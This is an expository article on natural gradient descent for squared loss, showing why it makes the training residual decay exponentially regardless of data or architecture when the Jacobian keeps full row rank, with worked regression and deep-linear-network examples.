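# Natural gradient descent in function space and why it makes the training loss fall exponentially

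## How a change in the weights changes the predictions

Natural gradient descent is a method for fitting a statistical model, such as a neural network, to data. It modifies gradient descent, the standard way of training such models, by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix before each step. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), Shun-ichi Amari argued that when a model's parameter space has its own geometric structure, the natural gradient, unlike the ordinary gradient, points in the direction of steepest change.

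Natural gradient descent can also speed up training. Under ideal conditions, it makes the training error fall exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the data or the network's design, whereas the speed of ordinary gradient descent depends heavily on both. To see why, it helps to track the model's predictions during training and treat the weights as a way to change them.

### Predictions, residuals and the Jacobian

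A model takes an input x and returns an output f(x, θ), where θ is the list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network the weights are the entries of a series of matrices: each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Suppose there are p weights and n training examples, each with an input and a target number. Stack the n outputs in one column to get the prediction vector f, and the targets in the same order to get y. The residual e = f − y lists the errors, and the squared loss adds up their squares:

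L = ½‖f − y‖² = ½‖e‖²

As a function of f, this loss is a round bowl with its only minimum at f = y. As a function of θ, it usually has a far more complicated shape, because f depends on θ in a complicated way. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) used this contrast in *Neural Tangent Kernel* by following the network's output during training in what they call function space. For a finite training set, function space is the n-dimensional space in which f moves.

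The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights, with one row per prediction and one column per weight. A small change d in the weights changes the predictions by J d, apart from an error of order d². For the straight line f(x) = ax + b with inputs 1 and 2, raising the slope a by a small amount raises the first prediction by that amount and the second by twice as much, while raising b raises both by the same amount as b. The rows of J are therefore (1, 1) and (2, 1). J is constant for the line, but for a neural network it depends on the current weights and so changes during training, which causes most of the difficulty in the theory.

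### Gradient flow and its rates

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jᵀe. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of it:

θ ← θ − η Jᵀe

where η is the step size, or learning rate. On a large dataset the full gradient is expensive, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a mini-batch, a small sample of the examples. The theory starts without either complication. It uses all the data in every step and lets η shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −Jᵀe. Training time t then corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A second use of the chain rule gives the motion of the predictions:

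df/dt = J dθ/dt = −J Jᵀe = −K e, with K = J Jᵀ

K is the n × n Gram matrix of the rows of J. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of rows i and j, so it is large when a weight change that raises the prediction on one example also raises it on the other. Jacot and colleagues named the corresponding function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel. The targets are fixed, so the residual changes at the same rate as the predictions, and de/dt = −K e.

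K is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that K scales without turning. Each has an eigenvalue λ that is zero or positive. As long as K stays constant, the residual's component along each eigenvector evolves independently of the others and is proportional to e^(−λt), so its contribution to the loss is proportional to e^(−2λt). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives this first for ordinary least squares, then applies the same algebra to networks with J in place of the fixed data matrix.

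For the line through two points, K has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 5) and the eigenvalues 6.85 and 0.146. The large eigenvalue corresponds to errors of the same sign in both predictions. Shifting the whole line corrects these errors, and after one unit of time only a thousandth of them remains. The small eigenvalue corresponds to errors of opposite sign. To correct these, the line must tilt about a point between the two inputs, so the slope and intercept have to change in opposite directions. After one unit of time, 86% of this error remains.

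A larger step size does not fix the imbalance. Each step multiplies a component of the error by 1 − ηλ, so once η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue, that component grows instead of shrinking. In the line example, setting η to 1/6.85 removes the fast error in one step, but the slow error shrinks by only about 2% per step. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains that, in general, the learning rate of gradient descent must suit the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress slow along the others.

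The spread is wider on real data. For 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits and a network with hidden layers 10,000 units wide, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. (They divide K by the number of examples, which only changes the unit of time.) The first component of the residual therefore halves in about 15 units of time, the second in about 640 and the third in about 890, and the remaining 509 halve no faster than the third. Because the first eigenvector is almost a constant function, the network quickly corrects the average level of its output, but takes over forty times as long to make comparable progress on anything that distinguishes one digit from another.

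Slow learning along directions with small eigenvalues can be useful. Jacot and colleagues point out that these directions are typically noisier, so stopping training early fits the main patterns and leaves out much of the noise. A method that made every component of the error decay equally fast would remove this benefit.

All these rates assume a constant K. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, and they also tested finite networks. After 200 steps of gradient descent, K had visibly grown in a network of width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000. The loss can still decay exponentially when K changes. Zhao gives a short proof that if every eigenvalue of K stays above some λ > 0 throughout training, the loss is at most e^(−2λt) times its initial value.

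If an eigenvalue of K is exactly zero, its component of the residual never shrinks. This happens when the rows of J are linearly dependent, and the simplest case is a dataset that contains the same input twice with two different targets. If the rows are independent, J has full row rank and K has an inverse. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019) point out in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the gradient Jᵀe is then zero only where e is zero, so as long as J keeps full row rank, training can come to rest only at a perfect fit.

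### Amari's natural gradient

The direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure the length of a step. Suppose we express the slope a of the line in units a hundred times larger, so that a = 100a′. The derivative with respect to a′ is a hundred times the derivative with respect to a, and any step in a′ changes a by a hundred times as much. The same learning rate therefore moves the slope ten thousand times as far, although the model and the data are the same. Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by the Euclidean distance between weight vectors, which changes with the units.

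In *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, Amari defines the squared length of a small step d as dᵀG d, where G is a positive definite matrix. Among all steps of a given small length, the one that lowers the loss most points along −G⁻¹∇L. When G is the identity matrix, this is the direction of ordinary gradient descent. Amari chose the Fisher matrix for G because of a theorem of information geometry, the study of families of probability distributions as curved spaces. According to the theorem, the Fisher matrix is the only metric on such a family that does not depend on how the family is parameterised.

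The Fisher matrix F is defined by treating the model's output as a probability distribution over possible labels. For a training input, draw a label from this distribution, take the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights, and multiply this column by its own transpose. F is the average of the result over labels and inputs. As *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains, the natural gradient measures the distance between two settings of the weights by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the distributions they produce. For a small step d, this divergence is ½dᵀF d, apart from terms of third order. Moving against the natural gradient F⁻¹∇L is therefore steepest descent when the length of a step is measured by how much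 it changes the model's output distribution.

For squared loss F takes a simple form. Let the output f_i on example i stand for a normal distribution with mean f_i and variance 1. The log-probability of a label y is then −½(y − f_i)² plus a constant, so that minimising the squared loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data. Write g_i for row i of J, set as a column. The gradient of the log-probability is (y − f_i)g_i, and its product with its own transpose is (y − f_i)² g_i g_iᵀ. Since y comes from the model's own distribution, the average of (y − f_i)² is just the variance, 1. What remains is the average of g_i g_iᵀ over the examples:

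F = (1/n) JᵀJ

The divergence gives the same answer more directly. Between two normal distributions of variance 1, it is half the squared difference of their means, which averages to ½‖J d‖²/n over the training set. For squared loss, Amari's distance is therefore the ordinary distance that a step moves f in function space. Zhang and colleagues also divide the loss by n, so the two factors of 1/n cancel and natural gradient flow follows −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe.

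The same expression also arises in the Gauss-Newton method for least squares, which replaces the model with its linear approximation f + J d and chooses the step d that minimises ½‖e + J d‖². This step satisfies JᵀJ d = −Jᵀe, and JᵀJ is called the Gauss-Newton matrix. Kunstner and colleagues derive it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is the sum of JᵀJ and a term that multiplies each residual by the curvature of the corresponding prediction. Gauss-Newton drops the second term, which is small when the residuals are small and zero when the model fits the data perfectly. Martens shows that, beyond squared loss, the Fisher matrix still equals a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix for a wide class of output distributions, including the softmax probabilities of classifiers, provided the softmax is treated as part of the loss and not of the network.

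Having both derivations matters because the geometrical one is incomplete. Martens objects that it is not obvious why a step of steepest descent in the space of distributions should reduce the loss more than a well-chosen step of gradient descent, and that the geometrical interpretation holds strictly only for arbitrarily small steps. Martens prefers to explain the method's speed by the Gauss-Newton connection, in which JᵀJ approximates the curvature of the loss.

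### When the matrix has no inverse

The formula with (JᵀJ)⁻¹ works for the line through two points, which has two weights and two examples. It fails if we add a third weight, such as the coefficient of an x² term, because adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2) to the curve then changes neither prediction. Amari's distance is therefore zero along that direction in weight space. In general, JᵀJ is a p × p matrix with rank at most n. When there are more weights than examples, as is common for neural networks, JᵀJ has no inverse and the equation JᵀJ d = −Jᵀe has infinitely many solutions.

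The Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, written with a dagger, selects the shortest of the possible steps. (JᵀJ)† has the same eigenvectors as JᵀJ, but each positive eigenvalue λ becomes 1/λ and each zero eigenvalue stays at zero. The resulting step has no component along directions that leave the predictions unchanged. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) gives the same recipe for models in general, choosing the possible step with the smallest Euclidean length. An eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes 1,000, while an eigenvalue of zero stays at zero, so a tiny error in an eigenvalue near zero can change the step enormously.

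JᵀJ and K have the same positive eigenvalues, which are the different rates at which gradient flow shrinks the components of the error along K's eigenvectors. Natural gradient flow divides by these eigenvalues, so if J has full row rank, the predictions obey df/dt = −e. One can check this by hand on a regression with two data points and three weights.

### Two meanings of "linear"

The equations de/dt = −e and de/dt = −K e, with K constant, are both linear in the residual e, so their solutions are exponentials. Under de/dt = −e, the residual shrinks as exp(−t) in every direction, and the loss shrinks as exp(−2t).

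Numerical analysts also use the word "linear" to describe the loss curve. A method converges linearly if the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every step. For example, an error that starts at 100 and loses a tenth of its current value per step goes to 90, 81 and 72.9, and its logarithm falls along a straight line. The name can be confusing at first because the error itself decays exponentially.

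Unlike natural gradient descent, a common variant makes the loss fall in a straight line, for example from 100 to 90, 80 and 70, reaching zero after ten steps. This variant computes the Fisher matrix with the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model, as the definition requires. Martens gives an example with a single weight θ and the loss ½θ², for which this "empirical Fisher" is θ². The flow is then dθ/dt = −1/θ, and the loss falls by exactly one unit per unit of time until it reaches zero.

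## A regression with two data points and three weights, worked by hand

We still need to prove that natural gradient flow, dθ/dt = −(JᵀJ)†Jᵀe, moves the predictions straight towards their targets when J has full row rank. The proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra, and we can also check the result numerically on a model small enough to work by hand.

### From the weights to the predictions

The proof rests on an identity that links the Fisher form of the update to the Gram form:

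(JᵀJ)†Jᵀ = J† = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)†

The left side contains the p × p matrix JᵀJ and the right side the n × n matrix K = J Jᵀ.

The singular value decomposition shows why the two sides agree. It splits J into a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, where v is a unit vector in weight space, u is a unit vector in function space, and σ is a positive singular value. The v's are mutually perpendicular, and so are the u's. A small weight change along v moves the predictions σ times as far along u. The pseudo-inverse J† replaces each term with (1/σ) v uᵀ, so it turns a desired change in the predictions along u into the weight change along v that produces it.

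On the left side of the identity, Jᵀ turns a residual of length 1 along one of the u's into a vector of length σ along the corresponding v. JᵀJ has eigenvalue σ² in that direction, so (JᵀJ)† divides by σ² and leaves a length of 1/σ, which is also what J† gives. On the right side, (J Jᵀ)† first divides by σ² and then Jᵀ multiplies by σ, so the length is again 1/σ.

Natural gradient flow is therefore dθ/dt = −J†e, and the chain rule gives the motion of the predictions:

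df/dt = J dθ/dt = −J J†e

Here J contributes another factor of σ, which cancels the 1/σ. Gradient flow doesn't divide by σ, so its two factors of σ, one from Jᵀ and one from J, multiply to σ². This is the eigenvalue λ of K that sets the speed of each component. *Error whitening* (Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for this cancellation because it turns every non-zero eigenvalue of J Jᵀ into 1.

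J J† keeps the part of the residual that lies along the u's and deletes the rest. If J has full row rank, there are n of the u's, they span all of function space, and J J† is the identity matrix. The Gram form confirms this directly, since K then has an inverse and J J† = J Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹ = I. The predictions therefore obey df/dt = −e, which gives

e(t) = e(0) exp(−t), L(t) = L(0) exp(−2t)

No eigenvalue of K appears in these formulas, so the data and the architecture have no influence on the rate.

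### Only the rank of J matters

The derivation doesn't require J to stay constant. Luo and Xiao (2021) prove this in *Generalized continuation Newton methods and the trust-region updating strategy* for systems of nonlinear equations with more unknowns than equations, which include fitting n targets with p > n weights. In the notation used here, the flow satisfies J dθ/dt = −e, so the derivative of exp(t) e is exp(t)(J dθ/dt + e) = 0. This means exp(t) e keeps its initial value for as long as the flow exists, however J varies. Luo and Xiao trace the flow back to work by Davidenko in 1953 and credit the exponential decay to Branin and Tanabe, who studied it in the 1970s, two decades before Amari's paper on the natural gradient.

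The fixed decay rates of gradient flow in very wide networks, by contrast, depend on K staying constant. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* that earlier analyses of Gauss-Newton training also assumed a constant K, whereas their own proof only requires K to stay invertible.

J can change during training, as in the one-weight model f = θ², where J = 2θ. With a single data point whose target is 1 and a starting weight of θ = 3, the prediction is 9 and the residual e is 8. Under gradient flow, the residual decays at the rate K = 4θ², which drops from 36 to 4 as θ approaches 1. Under natural gradient flow, dθ/dt = −e/(2θ), and the residual is 8 exp(−t) even though J falls from 6 to 2.

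If the target is −1 instead, no weight can reach it. The prediction still moves toward −1 at the expected speed until it reaches zero at t = 2.30. At that point θ = 0 and J = 0, so J has lost rank. The weight's speed grows without limit as t approaches 2.30, and the flow cannot continue. J can therefore change during training, but it must not lose rank.

### The example in numbers

Let the model be the curve f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂x + θ₃(x² − 0.01), with one data point at x = 0.1 and the other at x = −0.1. The third term is zero at both inputs, so θ₃ changes the curve everywhere except where there are data. The Jacobian is constant:

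J = [[1, 0.1, 0], [1, −0.1, 0]]

All three weights start at zero and the targets are −1 and 0, so e(0) = (1, 0) and the loss is 0.5. The prediction at 0.1 is too high by 1, while the prediction at −0.1 is already right.

The Gram matrix is K = [[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]]. Its eigenvalues are 2, for equal errors at the two inputs, and 0.02, for equal and opposite errors. The starting residual is an equal mixture of the two eigenvectors, (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1).

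Gradient flow starts with the weight velocity −Jᵀe = −(1, 0.1, 0), so the predictions move at −(1.01, 0.99). Both fall at almost the same speed, which moves the prediction at −0.1 away from its target. The error common to both points soon disappears, leaving a line at the right height with the wrong slope. The slope θ₂ must change from 0 to −5, but its initial speed is only 0.1 and it keeps slowing down.

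For natural gradient flow we need the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ. In this example JᵀJ is diagonal, with the entries 2, 0.02 and 0. Its pseudo-inverse is diagonal too, with the entries 0.5, 50 and 0. Multiplying the gradient (1, 0.1, 0) by it and changing the sign gives

dθ/dt = −(0.5, 5, 0)

Multiplying this velocity by J gives −(0.5 + 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5) = −(1, 0), which is exactly −e. The prediction at 0.1 therefore falls towards its target, while the prediction at −0.1 does not change. The Gram form gives the same velocity, since solving K z = e yields z = (25.25, −24.75), and so −Jᵀz = −(0.5, 5, 0).

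| Time | Residual, gradient flow | Loss, gradient flow | Residual, natural gradient flow | Loss, natural gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.558, −0.422) | 0.245 | (0.368, 0) | 0.068 |
| 5 | (0.452, −0.452) | 0.205 | (0.007, 0) | 0.00002 |

Between t = 1 and t = 5, gradient flow reduces the loss by only a sixth. At t = 5 the gradient's length is about 0.09, down from 1.005 at the start, so someone who watched only the gradient might conclude that training had nearly finished. Luo and Xiao describe an extreme case, a system of two linear equations whose coefficients are 1 and 0.000001. For that system, the standard rule of stopping once the gradient is shorter than 0.000001 can end the search while one unknown is still hundreds of thousands of units from its solution.

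Both flows converge to the same weights, −(0.5, 5, 0), because each starts at zero and stays in the plane spanned by the rows of J, and that plane contains only one perfect fit.

### Other weight changes with the same effect

Buffelli and colleagues also describe the update as model inversion. If we want the predictions to follow df/dt = −e, the weights must satisfy J dθ/dt = −e, a system of n equations in p unknowns. With more unknowns than equations, there are infinitely many solutions, and dθ/dt = −J†e is one of them.

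Any matrix R with J R = I provides another, because the flow dθ/dt = −R e gives

df/dt = −J R e = −e

In the example, R can have any third row, since θ₃ does not affect either prediction. One such choice produces the initial velocity −(0.5, 5, 7). The two residuals, and hence the training loss, match those under the pseudo-inverse at every moment.

The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest step because J†e is a combination of the rows of J. Any other solution equals J†e plus a vector that J maps to zero. That vector is perpendicular to every row of J, and therefore to J†e, so by Pythagoras adding it makes the step longer. Here the pseudo-inverse moves the weights at an initial speed of 5.02, compared with 8.62 for the velocity with the 7 in it. Luo and Xiao derive J† = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹ by looking for the shortest step that satisfies the linearised equations.

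Which step is shortest depends on how length is measured. *Sparse solutions of optimal control via Newton method for under-determined systems* (2019) uses the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of the Euclidean length. This measure favours steps with many zero entries, which suits the paper's goal of finding control signals that are off most of the time. A step chosen this way is not a fixed matrix times the residual, but it solves the same equations, so in the limit of small steps it would move the predictions along the same path.

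The choice does matter for inputs outside the training set. Suppose θ₃ moves at −7 times the current residual at 0.1, while θ₁ and θ₂ move as before. The training predictions still reach their targets, but the fitted curve equals −12.4 at x = 1, whereas the pseudo-inverse gives a line that equals −5.5 there. A fast fall in the training loss therefore doesn't show which curve is the better guess between and beyond the data.

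Buffelli and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence for finite steps. If J keeps full row rank, the residuals from runs with two different right inverses differ by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This lets them replace the pseudo-inverse in their image classifiers with a right inverse that takes less computation. They add that at finite learning rates, models trained with the two inverses may still learn and generalise differently.

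### Counting steps instead of time

The table compares the two flows at equal times, but the unit of time is arbitrary, and comparing them this way favors natural gradient flow. If we multiply the velocity of gradient flow by 50, its decay rates become 100 and 1. Its loss is then lower than under natural gradient flow at every moment after the start, although its weights follow the same path as before.

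Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*, explain why such a speed-up doesn't help in practice. A computer has to follow the flow in finite steps, which are subject to the stability limit of 2/λ. Speeding up the flow shrinks the largest stable step in proportion, so the number of steps stays the same. They propose comparing flows on a time scale where the fastest component decays at rate 1. On that scale, the loss in the example eventually decays as exp(−0.02t) under gradient flow and as exp(−2t) under natural gradient flow. The exponents differ by a factor of 100, the ratio of the eigenvalues 2 and 0.02.

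Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 removes the same-sign error in one step but multiplies the opposite-sign error by 0.99 in each step, so it needs 459 steps to shrink that error a hundredfold. The best constant step size for this problem is 0.99, just below the stability limit of 1. It leaves about 98% of both errors after each step, so a hundredfold reduction takes 231 steps.

Natural gradient descent multiplies the whole residual by 1 − η in each step. With η = 0.1, shrinking the residual a hundredfold takes 44 steps. With η = 1, a single step moves the weights from zero to −(0.5, 5, 0) and fits both data points exactly. One step is enough because the model is linear in its weights, so the linear approximation behind the step is exact.

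For curved models, Luo and Xiao set the step size to η = Δt/(1 + Δt), where Δt is the time the step is meant to cover, so η stays below 1 and approaches it as Δt grows. After each step they compare how much the residual shrank with how much the linear approximation predicted it would shrink. If the ratio of actual to predicted shrinkage is within 0.25 of 1, they double Δt, and if it is off by 0.75 or more, they halve it. The steps therefore stay close to the flow early on and approach full steps later.

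### Solving in weight space or in data space

The step counts of 1 and 459 don't measure computing time, because each natural gradient step also has to solve a linear system. The identity at the start of the section gives two ways to solve it. In weight space, the system has the p × p matrix JᵀJ, and it takes on the order of np² operations to build the matrix and p³ to solve the system. In data space, the system has the n × n matrix K, and the corresponding counts are n²p and n³. If the model has c outputs per example, J has nc rows, so nc replaces n in the counts for both methods.

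With a million weights and a thousand single-output examples, JᵀJ has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes each, while K takes up four megabytes. Solving in weight space would take about 10¹⁸ operations, and the whole data-space calculation about 10¹². The weight-space form needs less memory and computation only when there are fewer weights than rows in J. Terminology varies between papers. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* calls the weight-space matrix the "Gram matrix", while "Gram-Gauss-Newton" refers to the data-space update.

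In *Exact Gauss-Newton optimization for training deep neural networks*, Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues (2025) timed the data-space solution, with damping, on a single graphics card. Their batches had 32 examples with ten outputs each, which gives a 320 × 320 system. One solve took 0.0008 seconds for a model with 1,000 weights and 0.052 seconds for one with 2 million. The Woodbury formula, an older way of moving the inverse into data space, took 0.075 seconds for the larger model because it needs two of the slow matrix products instead of one.

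Storing J can be harder than solving the system. For the model with 2 million weights, J has 640 million entries. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing it for many architectures. The method takes a pseudo-inverse of the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual examples' losses, and it often builds that matrix's Gram matrix piece by piece without holding the full matrix in memory. Each step then takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes plus a small eigenvalue calculation. The shortcut fails for networks with batch normalisation, which makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch.

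The data-space form has two further limits. First, it is more sensitive to rounding errors, because forming K squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of J, here from 10 to 100. The hand calculation above already had to subtract 24.75 from 25.25 to obtain 0.5. Luo and Xiao therefore avoid forming K and factorise Jᵀ directly. Second, the identity requires the same Jacobian in the matrix and in the gradient. *The Advective Fisher-Rao Geometry of Deterministic Measure Transport* (2026) describes a natural gradient for generative models where the two Jacobians differ. The paper solves the weight-space system directly if the model is small, and otherwise approximates the solution with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of Jacobians with vectors.

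Even in data space, K is usually too large for a full dataset. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, and a classifier gives ten outputs for each, so K would have 600,000 rows and fill 1.4 terabytes. In practice people have to use mini-batches, which the derivation of df/dt = −e does not cover.

### Four conditions

For squared loss, the loss decays exponentially when J has full row rank, the steps are very small, every step uses all the data, and the inverse is exact, with no damping or cut-off. The two-point regression shows what each condition contributes, and we check every later case against the same four.

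J J† is the identity when J has full row rank. If we move the two inputs to x = 0.001 and x = −0.001 and keep the same targets, the rows of J are still independent and the loss still falls as exp(−2t), but the slope has to reach −500 instead of −5. If the inputs coincide, no curve can pass through both targets. The pseudo-inverse moves the shared prediction to the average of the targets, and the loss stops falling at 0.25. Extra weights would not help, because any model gives the same output for the same input.

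The chain rule becomes exact as the step size goes to zero. The regression does not need small steps because its J is constant, but the model f = θ² does. At θ = 3 with a target of 1, the residual is 8. A step with η = 1 should remove it but leaves 1.78, while a step with η = 0.1 should reduce it to 7.2 but leaves 7.218. The error is a hundred times smaller for a step a tenth as long.

A step that uses only part of the data can make predictions on the rest worse. The shortest weight change that corrects the prediction at 0.1 and ignores the other data point is −(0.990, 0.099, 0). It moves the prediction at −0.1 from its target to 0.98 below it, so the loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.48. If training continues by correcting the two predictions in turn, each step leaves 98% of the error, so the method has no advantage over gradient descent at its best constant step size.

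An exact inverse matters most for the smallest eigenvalues, which are the reason for using natural gradient descent. Damping with μ = 0.02 halves the decay rate of the opposite-sign error but slows the same-sign error by only 1%. A cut-off between the two eigenvalues, 0.02 and 2, treats the smaller one as zero. The opposite-sign error then never shrinks, and the loss stops falling at 0.25, as it would if the two inputs were the same.

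## Networks that only multiply weights together

The curve through two data points had a constant Jacobian, but neural networks multiply weights from different layers together, so theirs changes during training. The smallest model of this kind has two weights and one data point:

f = ab, J = (b, a), K = a² + b²

K is a single number here, and J has full row rank unless both weights are zero.

### A plateau that natural gradient flow skips

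If the target is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, the prediction f starts at 0.0001. Under gradient flow the weights stay equal and df/dt = 2f(1 − f). At first f grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own tiny value, so training begins with a plateau. The prediction is still only 0.005 at t = 2, then reaches half the target at t = 4.6 and 94% of it by t = 6. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. If both weights start at 0.0001, the prediction reaches half the target at t = 9.2.

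Natural gradient flow divides the gradient by K, which gives f = 1 − 0.9999 exp(−t). The prediction reaches 0.5 at t = 0.69, with no plateau. Both flows follow the line a = b in weight space and differ only in speed. Each weight initially moves at a speed of 50 under natural gradient flow, compared with 0.01 under gradient flow.

K grows 10,000-fold during the run, from 0.0002 to 2, but the residual decays at rate 1 throughout because J keeps full row rank.

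### Where the Jacobian loses rank

If both weights start at zero, J = (0, 0). The gradient is zero, so neither flow changes the weights. The loss stays at 0.5 although a perfect fit exists at a = b = 1.

A run that starts elsewhere can also reach the origin. With a target of −1 and a start at a = b = 0.01, the prediction should follow −1 + 1.0001 exp(−t), which crosses zero at t ≈ 0.0001. Natural gradient flow keeps a = b, so both weights must be zero when the prediction is zero. There J vanishes and the flow breaks down, as it did in the model f = θ². Unlike that model, this one can fit a negative target, here with a = 1, b = −1, but no path along the line a = b reaches those weights. Gradient flow also fails to fit the target, but it approaches the origin without ever reaching it.

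A small difference between the starting weights removes the obstacle. Both flows keep a² − b² constant, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same conservation law for gradient flow in longer products. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0.009, a² − b² stays at 0.000019, and K cannot fall below that value. The weight b passes through zero while a does not, and the prediction continues to −1 on schedule. But at the crossing the weights move at a speed of about 230, so a computer would need extremely small steps to follow them.

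Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski analyse this kind of breakdown in networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. In *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models* (2023), they prove that the loss decays exponentially if the flow exists for all time, and they trace a breakdown in finite time to K becoming singular. They rule this out by assuming that, at the start, the hidden layer's outputs on the training examples are linearly independent and the output weights are almost optimal. In the two-weight model, with b as the output weight, starting at a = 0.01 and b = 90 fits this description, because f is already 0.9 and K is 8,100, far from singular.

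*A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) has a similar restriction. Its proof for models with more weights than data points guarantees an invertible K only up to an "exit time".

### One full step from a bad place

Near the singular point, a finite step can greatly increase the loss even when the continuous flow would decrease it. With target 1 and a = b = 0.01, a step with η = 1 adds about 50 to each weight. The product jumps to about 2,500, and the loss rises from about 0.5 to 3.1 million.

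The linear approximation behind the step predicts a product of 1 because it leaves out the product of the two weight changes, 50 × 50. This term shrinks with η², while the intended change shrinks with η, and they are equal at η = 0.0004. The step stays close to the flow only when η is well below that value. Even a learning rate of 0.1 sends the product to about 25.

This run recovers because each later step replaces a with the average of a and 1/a. The weights roughly halve at each step until they are near 1, and after nine steps in total the product is within 0.02% of its target. A larger model is not guaranteed to recover, although very wide networks can take large steps safely under conditions that rule out starts like this one.

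### Depth and the speed of learning

A product of L weights behaves like a product of two, but the plateau can be far longer. For gradient flow, K is a sum with one term per weight, and each term is the squared product of all the other weights. If every weight starts at 0.5 and the target is 1, gradient flow takes about 32 units of time to get halfway to the target with ten weights and about 14,600 with twenty. Natural gradient flow takes 0.69 in both cases.

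*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the training time of gradient descent on such products can grow exponentially with depth. But *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, shows that with suitable initial weights and the best learning rate for each depth, a deep linear network takes only a finite amount longer to train than a shallow one, however many layers it has. The delay is inversely proportional to the initial strength of the whole product. The two results are compatible, because in the example above each extra weight halves the starting product.

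Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin proved in *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks* (2018) that natural gradient flow removes the dependence on depth in networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. The output of such a network is W x, where W = W_L ⋯ W₁ is the product of all L matrices. The network can only do linear regression, but its loss is not convex in the individual matrices and has the plateaus and saddle points of deeper models. The proof assumes squared loss, infinitesimal steps and exact averages over the data.

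Under these assumptions W obeys

dW/dt = W* − W

where W* is the ordinary least-squares solution. W moves straight towards W* at rate 1, so the loss above its minimum decays as exp(−2t) for any number of layers. The minimum need not be zero. With more data points than inputs J usually lacks full row rank, but the reachable predictions form a flat subspace, and the flow heads straight for the best point in it.

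The exponential decay holds for every generalised inverse of the Fisher matrix, not just the Moore-Penrose one. Bernacchia and colleagues also prove the converse, that if an update multiplies the gradient by some matrix and gives this decay for every possible target, that matrix must be a generalised inverse of the Fisher matrix. They exclude training that starts at a saddle point, such as with all weights at zero.

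### Errors sent backwards through inverses

The product of all the layers can be written as W = P W_i Q, where P is the product of the matrices above layer i and Q is the product of those below it. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, multiplies the output error by Pᵀ to pass it back to layer i. If the upper layers shrink the signal tenfold, they also shrink the returning error tenfold, even though layer i would need to change ten times more to correct the output.

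Bernacchia and colleagues found a generalised inverse that multiplies the gradient for each layer by two small matrices. One is the inverse covariance of the errors arriving from above, averaged over outputs drawn from the model, and the other is the inverse covariance of the signals arriving from below. When all the matrices are square and invertible, the transposes cancel and the update becomes

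dW_i/dt = (1/L) P⁻¹ (W* − W) Q⁻¹

Natural gradient descent propagates the error back through the inverse of the upper layers. By the product rule, layer i contributes P (dW_i/dt) Q = (1/L)(W* − W) to dW/dt, where P and Q are the products of the layers above and below it, so each layer supplies an equal share of the correction.

In the two-weight model this rule gives da/dt = −e/(2b) and db/dt = −e/(2a). At a = 2, b = 1 with target 3, a grows at a rate of 0.5 and b at 0.25, whereas the Moore-Penrose inverse of the whole Fisher matrix gives rates of 0.2 and 0.4. Both raise the product at a rate of exactly 1, but they can break down from different starting points. The layer-by-layer rule keeps the ratio a/b constant, so if both weights start positive and the target is negative, they always reach the origin. The Moore-Penrose flow avoids the origin when the weights start unequal.

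When the matrices are not square, pseudo-inverses replace the inverses, and W moves towards a projection of W* that depends on the current weights. A network with a narrow middle layer, for example, can reach only a low-rank approximation of W*.

### Why the off-diagonal blocks add nothing new

The Fisher matrix of a network splits into blocks, one for each pair of layers. For f = ab it is

F = [[b², ab], [ab, a²]]

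When a = b, all four entries are equal, so the off-diagonal ones are not negligible. Yet practical methods had been discarding them. The best-known of these methods, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), keeps only the diagonal blocks and approximates each by a Kronecker product of two small matrices.

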